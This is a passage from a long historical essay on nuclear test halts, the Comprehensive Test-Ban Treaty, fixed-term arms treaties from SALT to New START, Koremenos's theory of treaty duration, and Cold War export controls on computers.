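The resumed tests gave seismologists data they had lacked, but the evidence on whether a test ban could be verified was mixed. In December 1961, a 3-kiloton American test named Gnome, in a New Mexico salt bed, produced stronger signals than a 5-kiloton test in Nevada had, and stations as far away as Sweden and Japan detected it. But analysts using the signals estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was actually about 350 metres. The rules the Soviet Union had proposed would have classed the test as an earthquake and exempted it from inspection.

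Better earthquake records helped more, leading American scientists in 1962 to cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and above magnitude 4.0 from 600 to 170. *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, reported from that March's congressional hearings that detection had improved considerably since 1961.

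The United States could therefore ask for fewer inspections. It had demanded 20 a year on Soviet territory in 1961, but by late 1962 it was willing to consider 8 to 10. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three and regarded more as an opening for espionage. The two sides never agreed on a number. Even if they had, Kennedy might not have won the two-thirds of the Senate needed for a complete ban.

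In July 1963 the three governments agreed within ten days to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty also banned underground tests that spread debris beyond the testing country's borders. Governments could detect most of these tests from outside that country by picking up debris or sound waves with their own instruments, so the treaty did not provide for inspectors or monitoring stations. The negotiators included tests in space even though a Pentagon panel had warned in 1962 that they would be difficult to detect.

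The historian Barth traces the limited treaty to the failure to agree in 1959 on how to detect small underground tests. Another reason was that the American military wanted to keep testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on a large underground programme, well-funded laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better monitoring. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

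The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales found that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Apart from a brief attempt in the late 1970s, governments did not seek a complete ban again until the 1990s, about 25 years after the technical justification for exempting underground tests had ended.

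### How much of this work the halt caused

The halt coincided with the founding years of both test-ban seismology and arms control theory, but the treaty talks were the more direct cause of the growth in seismology. Killian appointed the Berkner panel because the proposed network was in trouble. The talks did not strictly need a halt, since negotiators met in 1962 and 1963 while both sides were testing. Still, the halt probably helped keep the talks going from 1958 to 1961, and with them the demand for research.

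American intelligence agencies would have wanted better detection anyway, to follow foreign weapons programmes. In March 1959 a panel advised Killian that work on detecting tests in space was necessary "independent of any pending decisions" on American testing, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for Killian* (1959). Seismic monitoring improved most after the 1963 treaty, when there were many underground tests to monitor.

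The moratorium's link to arms control theory is weaker still. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, attributed much of the new thinking to interest in preventing surprise attack, the subject of separate talks in Geneva in 1958. The Boston-area seminars that led to the *Daedalus* issue had also started by about 1958. Most of this theory would probably have appeared without a test halt.

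Even the research that the moratorium encouraged came too late to help it. Vela started ten months into the moratorium and did not deliver the monitoring Washington wanted until the late 1960s, at least five years after the moratorium had collapsed, so starting ten months earlier would not have made it ready in time.

### The American law of 1992

By 1992 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, and its main rival, the Soviet Union, had dissolved. The last Soviet test had taken place in October 1990. Mikhail Gorbachev declared a one-year halt in October 1991, which Russia continued. France suspended its tests in April 1992.

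President George H. W. Bush wanted to keep testing, but on 3 August 1992 the Senate voted 68 to 26 for a halt, with 17 Republicans joining 51 Democrats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. The White House had threatened a veto, but the sponsors had attached the halt to a large energy and water spending bill. Bush signed the final version that October.

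According to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*, the Senate amendment would stop testing for nine months. Over the next three and a quarter years, the government could carry out up to 15 tests, solely to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons. After 30 September 1996, it could not test unless Russia or another former Soviet state in its alliance did. The final law also asked the president for a plan to reach an international ban by that date.

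Eisenhower's offer had tied the length of the halt to the progress of negotiations. The 1992 law instead gave negotiators a fixed date by which to finish. It also allowed 15 tests, in response to the objection that older warheads might have undiscovered faults. This allowance may have helped to win votes in the Senate, but President Bill Clinton extended the halt in July 1993 and never used any of the tests.

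Opponents tried to loosen the law before the deadline, but the deadline stayed in place. In June 1996, Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid offered an amendment to relax the halt. The White House objected strongly, and supporters of the halt pointed out that China, the only country still testing, was about to stop (Congressional Record, 1996).

The law's final text also lifted the prohibition if any foreign state tested after the deadline, according to the U.S. Code's *Limitation on underground nuclear weapons tests*. On that wording, India's tests of May 1998 ended the legal ban less than two years after it took full effect. Since then the halt has depended on the decisions of successive presidents and on whatever duties the United States has as a signatory of the test-ban treaty.

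### Stockpile Stewardship

A government that cannot test its warheads by exploding them needs another way to know that they still work. In 1993 Congress told the Energy Department, which builds and maintains American warheads, to set up a programme for this, called Stockpile Stewardship.

Technicians take apart a sample of warheads every year and look for cracks, corrosion and other signs of ageing. Physicists study how aged materials behave. In underground "subcritical" experiments in Nevada, they use chemical explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They also X-ray imploding mock-ups and, at the National Ignition Facility in California, use lasers to create conditions similar to those inside a nuclear explosion. Scientists combine the results in supercomputer simulations of a whole weapon, which they check against records of past tests. Engineers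 replace parts that are wearing out. The directors of the three weapons laboratories report each year on whether the stockpile requires a test.

The stockpile stewardship programme costs billions of dollars a year, and much of its value to the testing halt is political. Kennedy had won the military's support for the partial test ban in 1963 by promising more underground tests, while Clinton offered the laboratories new machines and steady funding in place of tests. Critics in India and in the disarmament movement objected that rich nuclear states could go on refining their weapons by simulation. Some in the United States doubted that any simulation could fully replace a test.

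By 2025 the programme had become an argument for continuing the halt. Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. China has carried out only about 45 tests, so it would probably learn more from each new one than the United States would.

### The comprehensive treaty and the Senate

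Negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened in Geneva in January 1994, at the UN's Conference on Disarmament. They gained momentum in 1995, when members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend that treaty indefinitely as part of a bargain that included completing a test ban by 1996. France and China strained the talks by insisting on final test series. The conference required unanimity and India refused to agree, so the talks ended there in August 1996 without agreement (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*). Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later, six days before the American deadline.

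The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its monitoring system includes 170 seismic stations, matching the upper end of Penney's proposal, and instruments that detect sound waves in the air and oceans and radioactive particles in the air. Members can also demand an inspection at short notice, but only once the treaty is in force. That requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear reactors or research programmes, so any one of them could block it, including India, which had already refused to sign.

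On 13 October 1999, the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, leaving Clinton 19 votes short of the 67 he needed. Opponents argued that very small tests might escape detection and that Stockpile Stewardship was still unproven. The second objection had merit, because the laboratories had not finished the programme's main tools, and the National Ignition Facility opened only in 2009. Party politics also mattered. The Republican leadership allowed only a short debate, although 62 senators had signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, enough to show that many opponents did not want to defeat the treaty outright.

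The objection about the stockpile has weakened since then because the laboratories have maintained the weapons for more than three decades without an explosive test. The monitoring network has also performed better than its designers expected. It detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. Yet no later president has brought the treaty back for a vote.

The second halt has lasted about twelve times as long as the first, even without a treaty in force. The 1992 deadline and the laboratory programme helped, but conditions were also much easier. By 1992 the United States and Russia had tested hundreds of designs and were cutting their arsenals, whereas in 1958 both were still developing hydrogen bombs and missile warheads. India and Pakistan, which had more to learn from testing, tested in 1998. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

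### From Russia's withdrawal to late 2026

Russia ratified the CTBT in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position, but it remained a signatory. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, holds that every signatory is still legally bound not to test. The inspections that would help enforce this duty are not in place.

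On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the "Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Defense Department, tests nuclear weapons. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions, while others took it to mean test flights of missiles without warheads. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

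Vladimir Putin said on 5 November 2025 that Russia would respond if the United States or another signatory carried out a full test. The following September, Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium (Zakharova, *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026). Russian officials also blame Washington for the treaty's failure to enter into force (Kommersant, *Договор, не испытанный временем*, 2026). By then 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can enter into force had not done so: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

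Washington's case for testing rests on the claim that its rivals already test in secret. Early in 2026 it accused China of conducting a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. International and civilian seismic data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The association's director, Daryl Kimball, warned there that an American test would probably set off a chain of tests by other countries.

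These accusations raise the old problem of decoupling again. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) said the purpose was to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled explosion in a tunnel, the kind of test that American officials accuse China of hiding.

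Instruments alone may not settle such cases, and the treaty's inspectors cannot visit Lop Nur until the treaty enters into force. Kimball recommends that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary checks at their old test sites in the meantime. Campaigners first proposed this in 2005, and some governments then dismissed it as premature. In October 2026, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that American and Chinese officials had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories. China had raised the idea first.

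## Arms treaties with an expiry date, 1968 to 2026

The Soviet Union broke no treaty when it resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, because the halt had rested only on declarations. A fixed-term treaty binds its parties more firmly than declarations do, but they need a replacement by the time it expires. Between 1972 and 2010, Washington and Moscow signed a series of such treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, and they often had no replacement ready in time. The last one expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 also began with a fixed term, but its members made it permanent.

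### A five-year freeze on missile launchers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two resulting agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty tightly limited defences against missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement on offensive weapons would last five years. In his letter submitting both texts to Nixon, which the State Department has published, the secretary of state called the Interim Agreement "limited in scope and time", pending a fuller treaty. An account from the Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it "essentially as a holding action" that would give the negotiators time.

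The agreement froze the number of launchers, meaning the silos that hold intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the launch tubes on submarines. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the figures.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
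| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

A side had to dismantle one older launcher for each submarine tube it added above its 1972 number. Each side used its own satellites to check the other, and these could count silos and submarines well enough.

The Soviet Union had about 650 more launchers than the United States, and Nixon's critics attacked the agreement for accepting this. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972*, which appear to be talking points for American officials, give the administration's answer that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union was still building. A freeze would therefore not stop Washington from building anything it intended to build. The notes acknowledge that the Soviet Union may not have meant to go any higher, in which case the freeze caused little delay.

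The United States also tried to put pressure on the next round of talks. On 9 May 1972 its chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, formally stated that failure to reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years could endanger its supreme interests and would be a basis for leaving the ABM Treaty. Five years passed without such an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty. It had shut down its only anti-missile site in 1976, so it had little to gain from leaving and the threat had lost its force. When it withdrew in 2002, it cited the danger of missiles from states such as North Korea and Iran.

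### How warheads multiplied under the freeze

The Interim Agreement limited missile launchers but not warheads. The protocol reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I* counts every modern submarine missile towards the limit, whatever type of submarine carries it. But a missile with ten warheads still counted as one, and by 1972 the United States was already fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets.

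According to the briefing notes, MIRVs would raise the American land-based force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without a single new silo. That figure matches the final force of 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and about 500 older missiles with one. The submarine force grew more. After the US Navy put Poseidon missiles, which carried about ten warheads each, into 496 of its 656 tubes, the force went from about 650 warheads to about 5,100, if each older submarine missile counts as one warhead.

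The Soviet Union first tested MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them about two years later. Its new land-based missiles were larger than the American ones, so each could carry more warheads. The figures below include bombers. The 1972 and 1977 figures are Pentagon estimates from the time, while the later ones follow the counting rules of the 1991 treaty, so comparisons between the two sets are approximate.

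| Year | American strategic warheads | Soviet or Russian strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1972, freeze begins | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |
| 1977, freeze expires | about 8,500 | about 4,000 |
| 1990, before START I | about 10,600 | about 10,300 |
| 2001, START I cuts complete | about 5,900 | about 5,500 |

The combined total therefore grew by about half during the five-year freeze. As with cruisers after 1922, the competition moved to what the agreement did not limit.

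Negotiators had discussed a ban on MIRVs in 1970. The United States proposed to stop testing and deployment but insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, which Moscow would not accept. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed tests, and Washington objected that it could not see into factories. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* attributes the failure partly to a late start. The talks were due to open in autumn 1968 but began a year later, after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. During the delay, the United States successfully tested MIRVs, and it is much harder to ban a weapon that only one side has tested. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the talks as Nixon's national security adviser, said in December 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would mean.

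### Vladivostok and SALT II

Talks on a successor began in November 1972, so the negotiators had almost the whole five years. Congress had approved the Interim Agreement on the understanding that a future treaty would not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev accepted equal ceilings at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have 2,400 missiles and bombers, including up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, which was more than the roughly 1,050 MIRVed missiles the United States was planning.

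A year later the two delegations had a joint text. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) has twenty articles, including a limit on MIRVs, and a protocol on how to verify it. The governments then spent years arguing over two systems that had seemed secondary in 1972, American cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire. In March 1977 President Jimmy Carter proposed much deeper cuts than those agreed at Vladivostok, and Brezhnev rejected them. The Interim Agreement expired that October, but each government announced that it would keep observing the limits while the talks continued.

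Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It would have reduced the Vladivostok ceiling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. It also limited the number of warheads on each type of missile, and it counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as carrying them, because satellites could not show which missiles actually did. The treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985, so it would have lasted slightly less time than it had taken to negotiate. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never held one.

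Both governments still kept to most of the limits. President Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against SALT II, followed them until 1986, then abandoned them, citing Soviet violations. By then, the two countries had followed an expired agreement and then an unratified one for nine years. This informal restraint was better than nothing, but it left large numbers of warheads in place, and either side could end it with an announcement.

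### START I and New START

Reagan's negotiators began the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks in 1982. Nine years later the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) cut each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, under counting rules that favoured bombers. It ran for 15 years from its entry into force in December 1994, and the parties could extend it by five years at a time. Unlike the SALT agreements, it allowed inspectors at missile bases, and the two governments regularly exchanged detailed data on their forces. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. It never took effect, and Russia abandoned it the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

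The parties let START I expire on 5 December 2009 without a successor in force. A short treaty from 2002 still limited deployed warheads but did not provide for inspections, so American inspectors lost access to Russian bases. Koremenos (2016) writes in *(Re)discovering the continent* that many experts regarded those inspections as "the holy grail". New START restored them fourteen months later, in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

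New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The presidents could agree to this by exchanging notes, without going back to the Senate. They did so in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed, which gave them until 5 February 2026 to prepare a replacement.

Talks on a successor to New START hardly began. The United States and Russia held three meetings on strategic stability during Joe Biden's presidency, and Washington broke off the dialogue after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, though it promised to keep to the numerical limits. New START had taken about 22 months from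 the start of talks to entry into force. At that pace, and with good will on both sides, work on a successor would have had to start by April 2024 for it to be in force when New START expired.

### After February 2026

Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the New START limits for another year if the United States did the same. Kommersant reported in August 2026 that Washington had refused because it wanted a better agreement that included China. When the treaty ended, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked, but saw little agreement on what a new treaty would contain. The six months ended in early August with no new treaty.

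MIRVs now make the end of the limits more dangerous. Under New START, both countries kept many missiles loaded with fewer warheads than they can hold. Each American Minuteman III, for instance, carries one warhead but was built for three. A government can add stored warheads to its missiles much faster than it can build new missiles. In July, the Russian state broadcaster Vesti reported that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, had accused Washington of confirming that it was ready to add warheads and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. He acknowledged that the United States had not directly announced an increase.

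At the end of September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would be long and need experts (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). His complaint is somewhat hollow, since Russia itself had suspended the old treaty's inspections and data exchanges three years before, but his estimate of the work is reasonable.

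On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting of its kind. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association points out that their joint statement contains no steps towards limiting arsenals. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* that Trump's trip had produced few tangible results. In a possible opening, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But Trump told Fox News that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping its build-up.

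By early December, the two largest nuclear powers had gone ten months without a treaty limit on their long-range weapons, with only a promise to talk in its place.

### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty began with 25 years

The NPT recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

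In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty that would permanently ban new nuclear powers. Several industrial states without nuclear weapons, notably Italy and West Germany, refused to make a permanent promise. They did not know how many of their neighbours would join, or whether the American alliance that protected them would last as long as their promise. They feared that inspections would hold back their nuclear industries or expose commercial secrets. Some Europeans also worried that the treaty would stand in the way of a united Europe, which might one day want its own deterrent. And if the nuclear powers did not disarm, states bound by a permanent promise could respond only by withdrawing.

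Koremenos describes long, hard bargaining over the Non-Proliferation Treaty in which the superpowers eventually gave way. The final text set a term of 25 years from entry into force, which came in March 1970. The members would then hold a conference and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Every option kept the treaty going for at least a while, and the decision would bind all members without new ratifications. SALT II, by contrast, needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate while relations with Moscow were collapsing.

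The text also provided for a conference every five years to review how the treaty was working. Some of the fears of 1968 faded as West Germany and Japan built large nuclear industries under inspection and European integration went ahead. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991 after dismantling its small arsenal, France and China joined in 1992, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to give up the weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union dissolved. The complaint about disarmament persisted, and the review conferences of 1980 and 1990 ended without an agreed final document, largely because the nuclear powers had not concluded a complete test ban.

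### The bargain of 1995

At the conference in New York in April and May 1995, the United States and its allies wanted to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Indonesia and ten other states proposed a series of 25-year terms, which would have given members without nuclear weapons a regular chance to press their demands. Canada collected signatures for an indefinite extension from more than 100 states, a clear majority. But a divided vote might have weakened the treaty, so the supporters looked for terms that the rest could accept.

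South Africa proposed linking permanence to a set of principles by which members could judge the nuclear powers, and the conference adopted a package along those lines without a vote. Members would spend longer preparing for each review conference. The nuclear powers agreed to complete a test ban by 1996, to seek a ban on producing material for bombs, and to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. Arab states had objected to permanent obligations while Israel stayed outside the treaty, so the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a separate resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

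The members without nuclear weapons won many of these promises because the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first term was ending, and they had given up that leverage by the time the promises fell due. The test-ban treaty is still not in force, and governments have not negotiated a ban on producing bomb material. Disagreement over the Middle East zone prevented a final document at the 2015 review conference, and Russia blocked one in 2022. Supporters of the 1995 decision to make the treaty permanent reply that rolling terms would have encouraged governments to keep their nuclear options open as each deadline approached. That seems right for states near a rival with a weapons programme, but it does not answer the complaint that the nuclear powers have had less reason to keep their side of the bargain since then. Permanence also did not stop North Korea from announcing its withdrawal in 2003, since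 the treaty allows members to leave on three months' notice.

### Koremenos's theory of fixed terms

The central uncertainty in Koremenos's theory is how the gains from an agreement will be divided, which governments often cannot foresee. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) proposes making agreements flexible enough for the parties to learn and then renegotiate. Such an agreement resembles what economists call an "experience good", whose quality buyers discover only by using it.

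The online study notes *Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011) go through the model step by step. The simplest version has two states and two periods.

1. The states bargain over the expected division of the gains. The result reflects their relative power.
2. They choose between one agreement covering both periods and two shorter agreements with a renegotiation in between. They can also walk away.
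3. During the first period they watch what happens. The outcome mixes the agreement's own effect with unrelated events, which the model treats as noise.
4. If they chose the shorter agreements, they use what they have learned to reset the division. If they chose the longer one, a disappointed state has to put up with the result or break the agreement, which is costly.

In the fuller version, the parties choose between a permanent agreement and a fixed-term agreement followed by a permanent one, and they must also decide how long the fixed term should last.

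A little algebra shows the trade-off, in a simpler form than the article's own. Let A be the variance of the agreement's unknown effect on how the gains divide, and N the variance of the noise. By observing one period, a state can learn enough for a renegotiation to remove A²/(A + N) of the variance it would otherwise face in the next. If r measures how much the state dislikes risk and k is what renegotiation costs it, a fixed term is worth having when

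(r/2) × A²/(A + N) > k.

With invented values of r = 1 and k = 0.8, the results are:

| Uncertainty about the agreement (A) | Noise (N) | Value of renegotiating | Choose a fixed term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 8 | 4 | 2.7 | Yes |
| 4 | 12 | 0.5 | No |

A fixed term becomes more attractive as uncertainty about the agreement grows, but noise makes it less attractive because the parties learn little from experience if they cannot tell what caused the outcome.

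In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) tested predictions of this kind on a random sample of international agreements and found that fixed terms were more common where uncertainty was high, as predicted. The sample now contains 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, dating from 1925 to 2004 and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of coders judged the problems each agreement had to solve and another recorded its provisions, so that knowing a treaty's length would not influence judgements of its makers' uncertainty. Most of the agreements have a fixed term, including over 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones.

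*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) illustrates the theory with the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which assigned export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. Both sides could accept a temporary quota, though neither could have won a permanent one. The members changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Koremenos suggests judging how long the cooperation lasts rather than any single agreement.

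Fixed terms also make agreements quicker to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that states took twice as long to negotiate agreements without an end date. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) offers a reason. Governments that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to comply with an agreement, but also more reason to hold out for better terms before signing, since they will have to live with those terms.

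### How well the theory fits the two cases

Koremenos illustrates the theory with the NPT, and much of the case fits. The treaty's future members faced uncertainty in 1968, insisted on a fixed term, reviewed the treaty every five years and then made it permanent, which is the sequence in the fuller version of the model. Without the 25-year limit, some important states might not have joined.

But learning explains only part of the 1995 extension. In the model, states renegotiate because they have new information, and changes in bargaining power are left out. By 1995 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the United States was lobbying governments around the world to make the treaty permanent. The members also left the treaty's division of rights and duties unchanged and added separate political promises. Many members' main complaint was about disarmament, and on that issue 25 years of experience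 had given them more reason to distrust the nuclear powers.

The theory fits the SALT agreements in one respect, since the parties did correct the division of gains when Vladivostok replaced the unequal launcher limits of 1972 with equal ones. But the most important change during the five years, the growth in warheads from MIRVs, was foreseen. American officials knew in 1972 how many warheads MIRVs would add, and they used this to defend the lower launcher limit. They could also expect the Soviet Union to follow. Each side used the term to build what the agreement permitted, and by the time the successor was due, neither wanted to give up the thousands of new warheads in place. In Koremenos's model, the parties gain information as time passes, but here they also gained weapons that made the next agreement harder to reach.

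The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty on the same day as the Interim Agreement and gave it no end date, although the future of missile defence was at least as uncertain as that of offensive missiles. The Interim Agreement had a short term mainly because the negotiators had not agreed on more. An expiry date can therefore reflect unfinished bargaining, and a statistical test that finds short terms alongside high uncertainty may not be able to tell whether uncertainty or unfinished bargaining explains them.

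The theory also leaves out domestic politics. Koremenos takes each government's preferences as given, so the theory cannot account for the Senate's part in the fate of SALT II. The sample includes only agreements that entered into force, which excludes SALT II and START II. Koremenos discusses this selection problem in an appendix to the 2016 book. Because of it, the data cannot be used to estimate how often a treaty's fixed term runs out while its successor fails to take effect.

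The nuclear record looks better when judged as one continuing effort, as Koremenos judges the coffee agreements. Arms control between Washington and Moscow lasted from 1972 to 2026 and eventually brought warhead numbers far below their peak. Later negotiators could also build on earlier agreements. *Design in Context* (2014) argues that theories of treaty design neglect the agreements that partners already have with each other, and New START supports this. Its negotiators needed only about a year, compared with nine for START I, because they could adapt inspection methods that both militaries had used for 15 years. By 2026, however, six years had passed since the last inspection.

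## Export controls from the Cold War to the supercomputer limits, 1949 to 2006

An export control needs the consent of every other country that could supply the same goods, which can be as hard to keep as a rival's consent to an arms treaty. In 1949 the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep Western technology from strengthening the armies of the Soviet bloc. CoCom rested on an informal understanding rather than a treaty, had no expiry date and lasted 45 years.

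In CoCom's last decade, the United States and Japan added a separate system of export controls for the fastest computers. It is the closest precedent for the AI chip controls that began in 2022, because it also came to rely on a threshold of computing performance. The United States raised that threshold seven times between 1994 and 2002.

### How CoCom worked

CoCom, which met in Paris, eventually had 17 members, comprising the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use industrial goods. Members had to agree unanimously to change a list, and each government enforced the lists through its own licensing law. The United States usually wanted longer lists than the Europeans did. Under European pressure, the members cut the industrial list sharply in 1954 and again in 1958.

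A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc could ask for an exception, which any other member could block. Governments' willingness to sell depended on the political climate. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study, records that the Ford administration let an American company sell computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries and approved others for Soviet air traffic control and a truck factory. Presidents Carter and Reagan cancelled several large computer sales in response to Soviet human rights policies and the invasion of Afghanistan. By the late 1970s the United States was asking for more exceptions than any other member. After the invasion it persuaded the others to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union, a policy that lasted until 1989.

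CoCom had no court and could not impose penalties, so members settled disputes by bargaining or acted alone. In the 1950s the lists were stricter for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain thought this pointless and ended the stricter controls on its own in 1957, and most other members followed. In 1982 Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan dropped the attempt within five months. In 1987 it emerged that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Pressure from the US Congress led both governments to tighten their enforcement.

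In *Economic Containment* (1992), the standard history of CoCom, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno argues that CoCom's effectiveness depended mainly on the quality of American leadership. The allies cooperated best when Washington limited its demands to goods of clear military value and followed the rules itself. They resisted when it tried to weaken the Soviet economy as a whole, as in the pipeline dispute. This fits the finding of *Hard Then, Harder Now* that CoCom's growth encouraged members to defect.

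### What the Cold War controls delayed

Computers offer some of the best evidence of delay. The Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, the most powerful machine the Soviet Union put into series production, could carry out 94 million calculations a second. The American Cray-1, first delivered in 1976, had a theoretical peak of 160 million. Soviet users were therefore at least ten years behind in access to such machines. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer, and judged the controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations".

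The controls worked so well partly because Soviet industry could not make good chips, which left it without a substitute for Western machines. But a ten-year delay in computers did not delay Soviet weapons by ten years. The Soviet Union deployed multiple-warhead missiles only about five years after the United States, although its designers had much slower computers. Fast computers helped with such work but rarely determined when it finished.

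*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, cites the "woeful state" of Soviet-bloc technology after the Cold War as evidence of CoCom's effect. This evidence is weaker because the planned economies also lagged in unrestricted goods.

The US National Academies reviewed the export control system twice. Their 1987 panel accepted the need for controls but wanted shorter control lists, and it judged that much of the technology the Soviet Union acquired came through espionage, which export licences cannot stop. The panel estimated that the controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year, according to *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*. That paper argues that the cumulative cost was far higher, because the controls fell hardest on the newest products, where American companies had their greatest advantage.

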